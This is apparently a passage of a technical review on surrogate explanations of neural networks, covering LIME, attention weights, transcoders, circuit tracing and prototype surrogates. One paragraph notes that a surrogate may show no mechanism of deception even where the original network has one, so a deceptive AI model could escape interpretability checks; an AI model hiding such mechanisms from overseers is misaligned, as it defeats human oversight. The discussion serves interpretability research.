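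Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can make nearly the same predictions from completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS. The model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too.

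Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't fit a curved effect of age. If age and race are correlated, giving race a coefficient can reduce the remaining error, even if COMPAS never used race.

She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term fits the email case well, because "the network flags emails that contain *complaint*" correctly summarizes the network's predictions for the 1,000 emails and is wrong only as an explanation of why the network flags them.

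### How much of the argument survives?

Rudin's claim that a perfect surrogate makes the network unnecessary is true if the surrogate needs only the text and matches the network wherever the company uses it. In that case, the company should probably switch to the surrogate. But even a perfect J-Miner scorecard would still need the network's activations, and a surrogate that is perfect on refund requests can't replace a network that handles every kind of email.

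Anyone who can run both models can partly solve the 90% problem by checking whether the two agree on the case at hand and discarding the explanation if they don't. This leaves some decisions unexplained, possibly the ones that matter most. J-Miner's scorecards, for example, failed to reproduce a third of their classifiers' mistakes.

It also helps to state which inputs the surrogate is supposed to hold for. *how far can observation take us* defines "observational faithfulness" as giving the same output for every input in a stated domain. The email surrogate is observationally faithful for emails that contain both words or neither. Stating this domain would at least warn a reader who receives an email with only one of the words.

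None of these checks would reveal that the surrogate uses the wrong word, because it agrees with the network on every test email and so has perfect fidelity. Rudin's point that a surrogate may use different features from the network therefore still holds, and testing it requires inputs on which the possible reasons would lead to different answers.

Her solution is to use an interpretable model from the start. The evidence for this is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful features. A model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Raw text doesn't come in that form, so this result is weak evidence that interpretable models would do as well on language tasks.

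### Simplified transformers on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how well a simplified model's agreement with the original on familiar inputs carries over to new ones. They simplified only one part of a small transformer, which should make agreement easier to achieve than with a separate surrogate.

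The part they simplified was attention. For each token, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. A token pays most attention to the tokens whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
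- One-hot attention puts all of a token's attention on the single best match.

They fitted the directions and groups to a sample of 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no data.

#### Brackets

The first task was to close brackets in strings such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After training on 200,000 strings, the two-layer transformers almost always chose the right closing bracket, even when the pattern of opening and closing brackets was new. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

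Friedman and colleagues then reduced the second layer's keys and queries from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On familiar patterns, the simplified transformer made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified version deviated from it considerably. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

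To close a bracket, the network has to find the most recent open bracket at the same depth. The errors suggest that the simplified keys and queries preserved whether the depth was odd or even, but not the exact depth. The coarser information was usually enough in familiar strings, so the test didn't reveal what was missing.

One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, so someone relying on it would overestimate how well the network handles deeper nesting.

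#### Program code

For a more realistic task, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each layer had four attention heads, which are attention mechanisms that work in parallel. The researchers simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

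Agreement was consistently lower on the new languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names. For these words, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. This head seems to help copy earlier words, which requires attending to exactly the right place. The gap was smaller for spaces and for Java keywords, which are easier to guess from nearby characters.

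The researchers found no gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other features of human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next. They also suggest that fitting the simplifications to more varied data might close some of the gaps. The percentages show that fidelity has to be measured again on each new kind of input, but because the transformers were small, we can't infer how much fidelity a surrogate of a large language model would lose.

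### Treating every explanation as a surrogate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining networks has a similar problem, because many methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

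The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate, including explanations that are not models fitted to a network's outputs. Three choices define what the surrogate has to do:

- the queries, which are the questions about the network that the explanation should answer, and how much each one counts
- the admissible models, which are the forms the explanation may take
- the error measure, which compares the explanation's answers with the network's.

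Let $q(N)$ be the true answer to query $q$ about network $N$, let $S_e(q)$ be the answer according to explanation $e$, and let $D$ be the error measure. The quality of the explanation is its average error over queries drawn from the chosen distribution $\mu$:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(N),\,S_e(q))\big].$$

In the email example, each query checks whether the network flags one of the 1,000 emails. Suppose the admissible models are one-word rules, and the error is 1 when a rule disagrees with the network and 0 otherwise. The "refund" and "complaint" rules then both have an average error of 0. The paper calls such a task non-identifiable and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not an arbitrary one.

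More varied queries can solve the problem. Each of the 300 emails with both words gives two new queries, one with only "refund" deleted and one with only "complaint" deleted. The "refund" rule answers all 600 new queries correctly. The "complaint" rule gets all 600 wrong, so its average error over the 1,600 queries is 37.5%.

This framework makes the replies to Rudin more precise. Researchers should state which inputs and questions they used, how much error the best admissible model still makes, and which other explanations they couldn't rule out. They can still choose queries that favour their preferred explanation, but readers will be able to see which ones they chose.

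#### Four ways to fail

The paper distinguishes four problems that people often lump together:

- **Estimation error:** the explanation changes with the random sample or the settings, as LIME's explanations can.
- **Misspecification:** even the best admissible model fits badly. A linear model of "not bad" has this problem.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the rules for "refund" and "complaint".
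- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** researchers measure one thing and report another, for example by measuring agreement and claiming to have found the network's reasons.

The four problems need different remedies. More samples reduce estimation error but not the other three. Allowing more complex models can fix misspecification, but it can also worsen non-identifiability, because more models will then fit.

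#### Comparing a network with random copies

The paper also describes a test for explanations that have nothing to do with what a network learned. Researchers make copies of the network with random weights, apply the same explanation method to each copy, and count how many of the explanations fit at least as well as the one for the trained network. With $B$ copies, of which $k$ do at least as well, the p-value is

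$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random copies does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on probes, simple models trained to read a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes learn from the true labels, so they are not surrogates in the narrower sense. On film reviews, probes read sentiment from every layer of BERT much better than chance, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. The words carry information about sentiment, and some of it probably remains after a pass through random layers.

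Other properties gave different results. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies for parts of speech, and the final layers of Pythia-160m, a small language model, clearly did so for the locations of places. The test can therefore detect something that training added.

However, the test can't distinguish between the "refund" and "complaint" rules, because both fit the trained network perfectly and would get the same p-value. The paper describes passing such a test as a low bar.

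### Replacement models: surrogates of a network's internal steps

Requiring the surrogate to match the network's intermediate results as well as its answers can narrow down the possible explanations. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer usually contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP that predicts the MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers try to interpret each feature. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

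In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once with a cross-layer transcoder and kept the attention layers. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They call the result a replacement model. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

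The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Small errors still add up from layer to layer, and the replacement often gives a different answer.

#### Adding the error back

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that keeps the attention patterns from the original run and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. If the MLP outputs 0.70 and the transcoder outputs 0.55, the correction is 0.15. This preserves the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* notes, so the local model gives exactly the same answer as the original.

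The corrections guarantee that match, so it provides no evidence that the features are right. The corrections appear in the diagrams as "error nodes", which affect later steps but have no explanation. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

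Better evidence comes from changing something inside the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured effects on later features. They also made the same changes in both the original model and the local replacement model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Short steps in these diagrams are therefore better supported than long chains.

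The diagrams also leave out what determines where the model attends. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the diagram shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to this name because it followed "Aunt".

#### The right values by the wrong steps

A surrogate can match a network's intermediate results and still compute them through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny hand-built network. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and outputs true if exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

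A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that supplied the second layer's output directly, so the explanation skipped a step that the real network needs. Training encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features but adds little penalty when an already active feature also contributes to another layer.

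The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows the steps they actually take. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same model, had similar numbers across layers. We would expect this difference if the cross-layer transcoder takes shortcuts, but the difference doesn't prove that it does.

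*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the general problem to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list in different ways. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. In a discussion of the hand-built network, one reader cared about wrong steps only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers, but repairing the network by changing one of its steps requires knowing which steps it uses.

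#### The proxy fidelity problem

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a readable surrogate has learned the network's mechanisms or only reproduces its behaviour. They are particularly concerned about negative findings. If researchers search a surrogate for a mechanism of deception and find none, the original network may still have one, because the finding applies only to the surrogate.

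Barez and colleagues suggest testing surrogates with interchange interventions. Researchers take an internal value from a run on one input, insert it into a run on another, and check whether the network and the surrogate respond the same way. They could also train surrogates to pass this test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of why this can work. A network copies its true-or-false input to two places, A and B, and answers "true" if either copy is true. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every answer correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. If the input is false and a researcher sets A to true, the network answers "true", which the explanation with only B can't predict. Setting B to true instead rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves the explanation with both copies. It is obvious where to intervene in a network this small, but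 in a large language model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the competing explanations.

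## What do surrogates show about networks that already explain themselves?

When a network explains itself, researchers can compare its explanation with the surrogate's, and the two often differ. In a network simple enough to analyse mathematically, they differ because attention weights leave out what the network does with a word after attending to it, while LIME's coefficients include it. In larger networks, a difference alone doesn't show which explanation is wrong. The most informative tests therefore use networks or inputs for which researchers know part of the right answer.

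### Attention weights as an explanation

Besides a query and a key, an attention layer computes a third list of numbers for each token, its value. In a classifier, the query often comes from a special token that software adds to the text. The layer compares this query $q$ with each key $k_t$ and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{n})}{\sum_u \exp(q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{n})},$$

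where $n$ is the length of the keys. It then multiplies each token's value $v_t$ by its weight and adds up the results. In the simplest classifier, an output layer $W$ turns this sum directly into a score for the class:

$$f=W\sum_t \alpha_t v_t .$$

People usually read the tokens with the largest attention weights as the reasons for the prediction. Most networks have several attention heads with different weights, so people must first combine the weights, for example by taking the average or the maximum. This choice can change the explanation. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the class.

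Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in recurrent networks. On film reviews, the attention weights correlated only weakly (0.37) with how sensitive the output was to each word. They could also change the weights drastically without changing the output. In one negative review, the network put the highest weight on "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same output of 0.01. They concluded that "waste" and "was" couldn't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the words with high attention is misleading.

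In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that these alternative weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had inserted them separately for each text instead of training a network to produce them. They argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They also tested three sets of weights in a simple model that reads each word without its context. On film reviews, the model's F1 score was 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. But on two news tasks, the recurrent network itself did almost as well with equal weights, so its attention can't explain much there.

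### What LIME measures in an attention classifier

Both sides of this dispute relied on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead derived a formula for LIME's coefficients in a classifier with a single attention layer, like the one above. In their analysis, LIME replaces words with the network's placeholder for unknown words instead of deleting them. For one attention head, the main part of the coefficient for the word at position $t$ is

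$$\beta_t \;\propto\; W\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}\,v_{h,t}\right).$$

The first term is the word's attention times its value, passed through the output layer. The second is the same quantity for the placeholder $h$ at that position, with its attention calculated as if placeholders had replaced the whole text. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and the constant of proportionality, which Lopardo and colleagues give as 3/2, is the same for every word. If there are several heads, the coefficient is the average over them.

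Suppose the placeholder has an attention of 0.006 at every position, and the output layer gives its value a score of 0.5. Their product is 0.003. Three words from a long review might then have these numbers:

| Word | Attention | Score of its value | Attention × score | Minus the placeholder's 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.030 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0 |
| "dull" | 0.010 | −3.0 | −0.030 | −0.033 |
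| "with" | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | −0.003 |

"Film" gets three times as much attention as "dull", but its LIME coefficient is zero because its value contributes almost nothing to the score, and the placeholder would contribute the same amount. "Dull" has a large negative coefficient, although its attention weight is positive like all the others. "With" contributes nothing to the score but still gets a small negative coefficient, because replacing it with the placeholder would raise the score. LIME's result therefore depends partly on the choice of placeholder.

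Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and sensitivity-based methods provide more useful information than attention weights alone. The formula supports this for their network, but it also suggests that a surrogate may be unnecessary, because anyone who can read the attention weights can usually read the values and the output layer too, and could simply multiply them.

#### How far the formula holds

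The proof assumes that the text is long, though still much shorter than the longest input the network accepts, that no word occurs twice, and that attention is not concentrated on a few tokens. The assumption that no word repeats may not matter much. On a review with 99 tokens, only 71 of them distinct, the formula closely matched the coefficients from five ordinary LIME runs.

The formula also leaves out a side effect of replacing a word. Attention weights add up to 1, so replacing "film" in the example frees about 0.024 of attention for the other tokens. If their values have an average score of 0.5, this raises the total by 0.012, more than a third of the effect of "dull". The proof drops this effect because it is tiny for each of the other tokens, but it can add up over the whole text. The zero for "film" is accurate only if the other tokens' scores average close to zero.

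The most important limit is that the analysis covers only one layer. In deeper networks, later layers work with tokens that earlier layers have already mixed, and Lopardo and colleagues have no formula for this case. They trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME's coefficients for one negative review with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. Attention and LIME gave large weights to similar words in this review, but a single text is too little to establish a general relationship.

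### A linear surrogate for a medical coding network

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) fits a surrogate to DR-CAML, a much larger attention network with over six million learned parameters. DR-CAML reads a hospital discharge summary and returns a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. Its attention weights differ for each code, so it can highlight the passage most relevant to each one.

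The surrogate consists of 8,922 linear models, one for each code. Each predicts the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability from the words in the summary. This is a global surrogate, fitted to real summaries without any perturbations, so a word's coefficient for a code is the same for every patient. As a baseline, the researchers trained linear classifiers of similar complexity on the true codes. They then compared both with DR-CAML's outputs on new summaries:

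| Measure of agreement with DR-CAML | Surrogate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.794 | −0.195 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.498 | 0.036 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.608 | −0.135 |
| AUC, average over codes (macro) | 0.980 | 0.734 |
| AUC, all decisions pooled (micro) | 0.995 | 0.936 |
| F1, average over codes (macro) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| F1, all decisions pooled (micro) | 0.416 | 0.353 |

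The surrogate scores almost perfectly on macro AUC but very poorly on macro F1. AUC depends only on whether the surrogate ranks the summaries to which DR-CAML assigns a code above the others. F1 compares yes-or-no decisions, so it also depends on the cut-off, which was 0.5 for the surrogate. Suppose DR-CAML gives a code probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for three summaries, and the surrogate returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The surrogate ranks them correctly, so AUC is 1, but all its outputs are below 0.5, so it never assigns the code and F1 is 0. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the gap, because the surrogate's outputs need not be proper probabilities.

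Rare codes probably also lower the F1 scores. If DR-CAML assigns a code to 10 of 10,000 patients, an AUC of 0.98 means that about 200 of the other patients rank above a typical patient among the ten. A cut-off low enough to include all ten could also include about 200 others, for an F1 of only 0.09, so a better cut-off might not help much with rare codes. Macro scores give rare and common codes equal weight, which would explain why macro F1 is so much lower than micro F1.

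The correlations are puzzling too. Pearson's correlation compares the values themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only their order. Kendall's is usually closer to zero than Spearman's, but here it is higher for the surrogate, and for the baseline the two have opposite signs. An accidental swap of the labels "Pearson" and "Spearman" would explain both oddities. The surrogate would then match DR-CAML's order (0.794) better than its exact values (0.498), which is consistent with the AUC and F1 results. The swap is only an inference from these numbers, and nothing else in the paper confirms it.

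Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that a critic of post-hoc explanations, such as Rudin, might prefer to discard DR-CAML and use the surrogate alone. Measured against the true codes, the surrogate's macro AUC was almost as high as DR-CAML's (0.901 against 0.906), but its micro F1 was much lower (0.326 against 0.536). At the current cut-off, the surrogate would assign codes much less accurately than DR-CAML.

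#### Were the surrogate's explanations more plausible?

The researchers also compared the two kinds of explanation on 99 summaries. Each method picked a passage of 14 tokens to justify a code. The surrogate chose the four consecutive words with the highest average coefficient, plus the five words on each side, while DR-CAML used its attention weights. The surrogate's passage counted as informative in 65 cases and DR-CAML's in 48.

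Wood-Doughty and colleagues had a classifier rate these passages in place of a clinician. They trained it on one clinician's ratings of passages from an earlier study. It was right on 67% of passages left out of its training, or 61% when they left out all passages from the same summary. Always answering "uninformative" would have been right 58% of the time, since the clinician had rated 42% of passages informative. When the researchers accounted for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges for the two methods overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the surrogate and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML.

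A more basic flaw is that the classifier can't check whether a passage matches the description of the code. It turns both into lists of numbers, joins the lists and applies a logistic regression, which scores the passage and the description separately and adds the scores. A passage about pneumonia therefore gets the same score whether it is paired with the code for pneumonia or the code for a broken leg. The 65 passages may simply contain more medical vocabulary. The result is weak evidence even for plausibility, and it doesn't show whether attention or the surrogate better describes how DR-CAML works.

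### Testing surrogates on words that the network ignores

Measuring faithfulness directly requires knowing which words a network used. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, obtained part of this knowledge from rationale-selecting networks, in which one module selects words and a second predicts from those words alone. They trained three of these networks on beer reviews, one each to predict ratings of appearance, aroma and palate on a scale from 0 to 1.

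Ignored words can still influence the rating if they affect which words the first module selects. For example, a network might select only "very" from "very good" and only "not" from "not good", then give the first a high rating and the second a low one. "Good" matters in both cases, although the second module never receives it. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. To exclude it, they ran the network again on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the first module selected all of them again. Removing all the ignored words together then doesn't change the rating, because the second module receives the same input. "Very" on its own would fail this test if the network selects it only next to "good".

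The check removed between 16% of reviews (for appearance) and 72% (for aroma). The researchers then kept only reviews with at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a selected word whose removal changed the rating by at least 0.1. This left about 44,600 reviews across the three aspects. A faithful explanation should rank the clearly relevant words above all the ignored ones.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) reports these error rates for LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X, a method that trains a separate network to choose a fixed number of informative words. The first number in each cell is the share of reviews where an ignored word ranked first. The second is the share where at least one ignored word ranked above a clearly relevant one.

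| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2% / 24.4% | 14.8% / 32.1% | 2.9% / 13.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.7% / 16.8% | 4.2% / 13.5% | 2.7% / 9.2% |
| L2X | 6.6% / 28.9% | 13.0% / 31.6% | 12.8% / 29.8% |

For one review, the network based its palate rating only on the word "gorgeous", which describes how a beer looks. L2X left this word out of its top five and included "mouthfeel", which is much more relevant to palate. A person judging by plausibility would probably have preferred L2X's explanation, even though the network did not use "mouthfeel".

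Some of these errors are not mistakes by LIME's or SHAP's own standards. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model uses only "very good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" ranks above "very" because it changes the output in altered copies without "very good". If a rationale-selecting network worked like this model, the test would count that ranking as an error, although it correctly describes the network's behaviour on the altered copies.

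This makes L2X's results more surprising. L2X did worse than Kernel SHAP on both measures for every aspect, even though it tries to find the words used for the review itself, which is what the test measures. Camburu and colleagues suspect the problem is that L2X selects a fixed number of words, which they set to between 13 and 23 depending on the aspect. Most reviews had only one or two clearly relevant words.

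A low error rate would not prove a method faithful in general, because the test covers only words whose role is known. The test can also be too strict. Camburu points out that some ignored words may matter individually but cancel each other out, so removing them together has no effect. Still, LIME's 15% error rate on aroma reviews is a serious concern for anyone who reads only the top-ranked word.

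### Attention and LIME in question answering

In *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019) also created inputs for which they knew part of the right answer. Their network fills in blanks such as the one in "Walt Disney himself was the original voice of ___", using stored facts and sentences about the people and things mentioned. It attends to these facts in three rounds, so its attention weights provide a score for each fact. For LIME, the researchers used masks that keep or remove whole facts. A third method, input perturbation, removes one fact at a time and measures how much the chosen answer's score falls.

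The researchers mixed real facts with fake ones, which they made by taking facts from another question and swapping the names, as in "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney." They used only questions that the network answered correctly from the mixture but not from the fake facts alone. An explanation passed if its top-ranked fact was real.

| Method | Share of 2,661 questions passed |
|---|---|
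| Random choice | 55% |
| Attention, first round | 69% |
| Attention, average of three rounds | 78% |
| Attention, last round | 80% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Input perturbation | 97% |

Attention may score lower partly because its formula can give a fake fact a high weight for matching the question, even when the fact's value contributes little to the correct answer. Input perturbation and LIME can detect this difference between weight and contribution because they measure a fact's effect on the answer.

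LIME might have done better with more perturbations. It used 1,000 for each question, but some questions had up to 5,500 facts, and a regression can't determine 5,500 coefficients from 1,000 results. Input perturbation avoids this problem because it needs only one extra run per fact. But if two facts each support the answer, removing either one may change almost nothing, so both can get low scores.

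Sydorova and colleagues also showed 25 people explanations from this network and from a less accurate one that had given the same answer. The participants chose the list of facts that explained the answer better. On a scale where 1 means always preferring the accurate network's list and 0.5 means no preference, the average was 0.386 with attention, 0.476 with LIME and 0.524 with input perturbation. With attention, then, people tended to prefer the less accurate network's list. The three methods rank in the same order as in the fake-facts test, but this is weaker support than it seems, because input perturbation produced identical lists for the two networks in 120 of 200 cases and so its score was bound to be close to 0.5.

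### What can disagreement prove?

Jain and Wallace treated attention's weak correlation with other methods as evidence against it, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this reasoning. Neely, Schouten and colleagues challenged it in *Order in the Court* (2021), which compared attention with LIME and four other methods on five language tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation between the methods' rankings of all the words in a text. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

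The methods other than attention had an average correlation of 0.43 with each other on a recurrent network, but only 0.11 on DistilBERT, a transformer. At 0.11, two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 55% of the time. Attention's average correlation with the other methods was 0.18 on the recurrent network and 0.17 on DistilBERT, so on DistilBERT it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. Low agreement is therefore not a reason to reject attention alone, since it would count against the other methods too. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) likewise suggests, based on experiments with tabular data, that disagreement may increase with model complexity.

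Neely and colleagues argue that agreement can't measure the quality of an explanation unless the correct ranking is known. Several rankings may be equally faithful, because each captures only part of what the network does. In many reviews, a few strong words determine the label and the order of the rest hardly matters. Suppose three words determine the label of a 40-word review, and two methods both rank them at the top in the same order but rank the other 37 at random. The expected Kendall correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.15.

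When two explanations disagree, at least one must be wrong if they describe the same thing, but attention and LIME often describe different things. In the earlier example, "film" had a high attention weight and a LIME coefficient of zero, and both numbers were correct. It would be a mistake to read the attention weight as the effect of replacing the word. The beer reviews and fake facts provide stronger evidence because they test each method against something known about the network or its input, rather than against another method.

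Agreement can also be misleading. Neely and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP for the recurrent network on film reviews. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients, so the two would probably agree even where both were wrong. Neely and colleagues therefore left such closely related pairs out of their averages.

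## What is gained when the surrogate is itself a self-explaining network?

A linear model over words is easy to read, but it misses much of the information a large language model uses in a text, as the literal-word scorecards in the J-Miner experiments showed. A self-explaining network can be a stronger surrogate and still provide explanations, for example by comparing sentences with stored examples or by passing every prediction through named concepts. However, part of this surrogate is also a deep network, so a reader can follow only the surrogate's last steps.

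### ProtoSurE: comparing sentences with prototypes

In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) trained a prototype network, ProtoSurE, to reproduce the labels that a large language model gives to texts. They prompted the language model to answer with only a label, such as A for a positive review and B for a negative one, and trained the network on these answers.

ProtoSurE processes a text in four steps:

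1. It splits the text into sentences at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks.
2. A ready-made text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers. An attention layer mixes the tokens of a sentence, and a weighted average of the results gives one list for the whole sentence, its embedding.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each sentence embedding and each prototype, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
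4. A linear classifier multiplies the similarities by its weights for each class and adds up the products over all prototypes and sentences. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

For the hotel review with the spotless room, the full score for the positive class comes from these products:

| Sentence about | Prototype | Similarity | Weight for positive | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
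| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | | 2.02 |

The negative class gets only 0.45, so the prediction is positive. This simplified example shows only the most important prototype for each sentence. In the actual network, every sentence has some similarity to every prototype.

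In the AAAI paper's example, the breakfast exceeded expectations. In the earlier version, Wei and colleagues used a breakfast with a few cold pastries and excellent coffee, and gave it the same similarity (0.75) and contribution (0.45). These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a similarity score can be hard to interpret. A sentence can be similar to a prototype in topic, opinion or both, and the reader can't tell which from a single number.

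#### Guidance from the target's attributions

The attention layer gives extra weight to tokens that mattered to the target model. The researchers first compute an attribution for each token with a method that traces gradients through the target's attention layers. They divide the scores by their sum within the sentence and add the results, $\hat r$, inside the usual attention formula:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+\hat r\right).$$

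$Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys of the tokens, $d$ is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. If no attribution is negative, the values of $\hat r$ in a sentence also add up to 1. A token with a tenth of the attribution then has its unscaled weight multiplied by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, and a token with all of the attribution has its unscaled weight multiplied by only $e$, or about 2.7.

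Adding the attributions raised average agreement with the target by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, for example from 91.1% to 91.9% for Llama 3.1, as expected from such light guidance. ProtoSurE therefore loses little without gradients, which is useful because computing them requires white-box access.

#### The three-part loss

Training minimizes

$$L=\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,\tilde y)-\frac{0.1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\max_i \cos(h_i,p_k)+\frac{0.1}{P(P-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\left|p_j^{\top}p_k\right| .$$

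The first part is the cross-entropy between the target's label $\hat y$ and the surrogate's prediction $\tilde y$, which is large when the surrogate gives the target's label a low probability. The second part pulls each of the $P$ prototypes $p_k$ towards the embedding $h_i$ of at least one training sentence. The third part penalizes overlap between prototypes.

The prototypes start as the centres of groups of similar training sentences, and training then moves them. Average agreement for Llama 3.1 was 90.9% when the prototypes could move and 89.7% when they stayed at their starting points. To make a prototype readable, ProtoSurE displays the training sentence closest to it.

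#### Agreement with the target

Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on four open target models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. On average, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the target for 89.6% of texts. The 16 individual results, listed in the earlier version of the paper, range from 70.2% (Llama 3.2 on encyclopedia entries) to 98.7% (Mistral on hotel reviews).

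A self-explaining surrogate needs few examples. When trained on 128 hotel reviews labelled by Llama 3.1, it reached 96.5% agreement with that model, compared with 98.4% when trained on 1,024. Anyone who can query a model 128 times can therefore build a fairly close copy of it for a simple task.

The comparison leaves out a linear surrogate over words, so it doesn't show how much agreement the more complicated network adds. Hotel reviews may be easy, since ten prototypes were enough for 96.7% agreement on them in the earlier version. The choice among five text encoders changed average agreement by only 0.7 points, which suggests any good encoder already separates the classes well. The averages also combine the target's correct answers with its mistakes, although agreement on mistakes is the stricter test.

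#### Deletion tests

Wei and colleagues also ranked the sentences by their contributions and deleted them from the target's input. These are averages over three of the models and all four data sets:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoSurE | 0.175 | 0.130 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.151 |
| SHAP | 0.128 | 0.162 |

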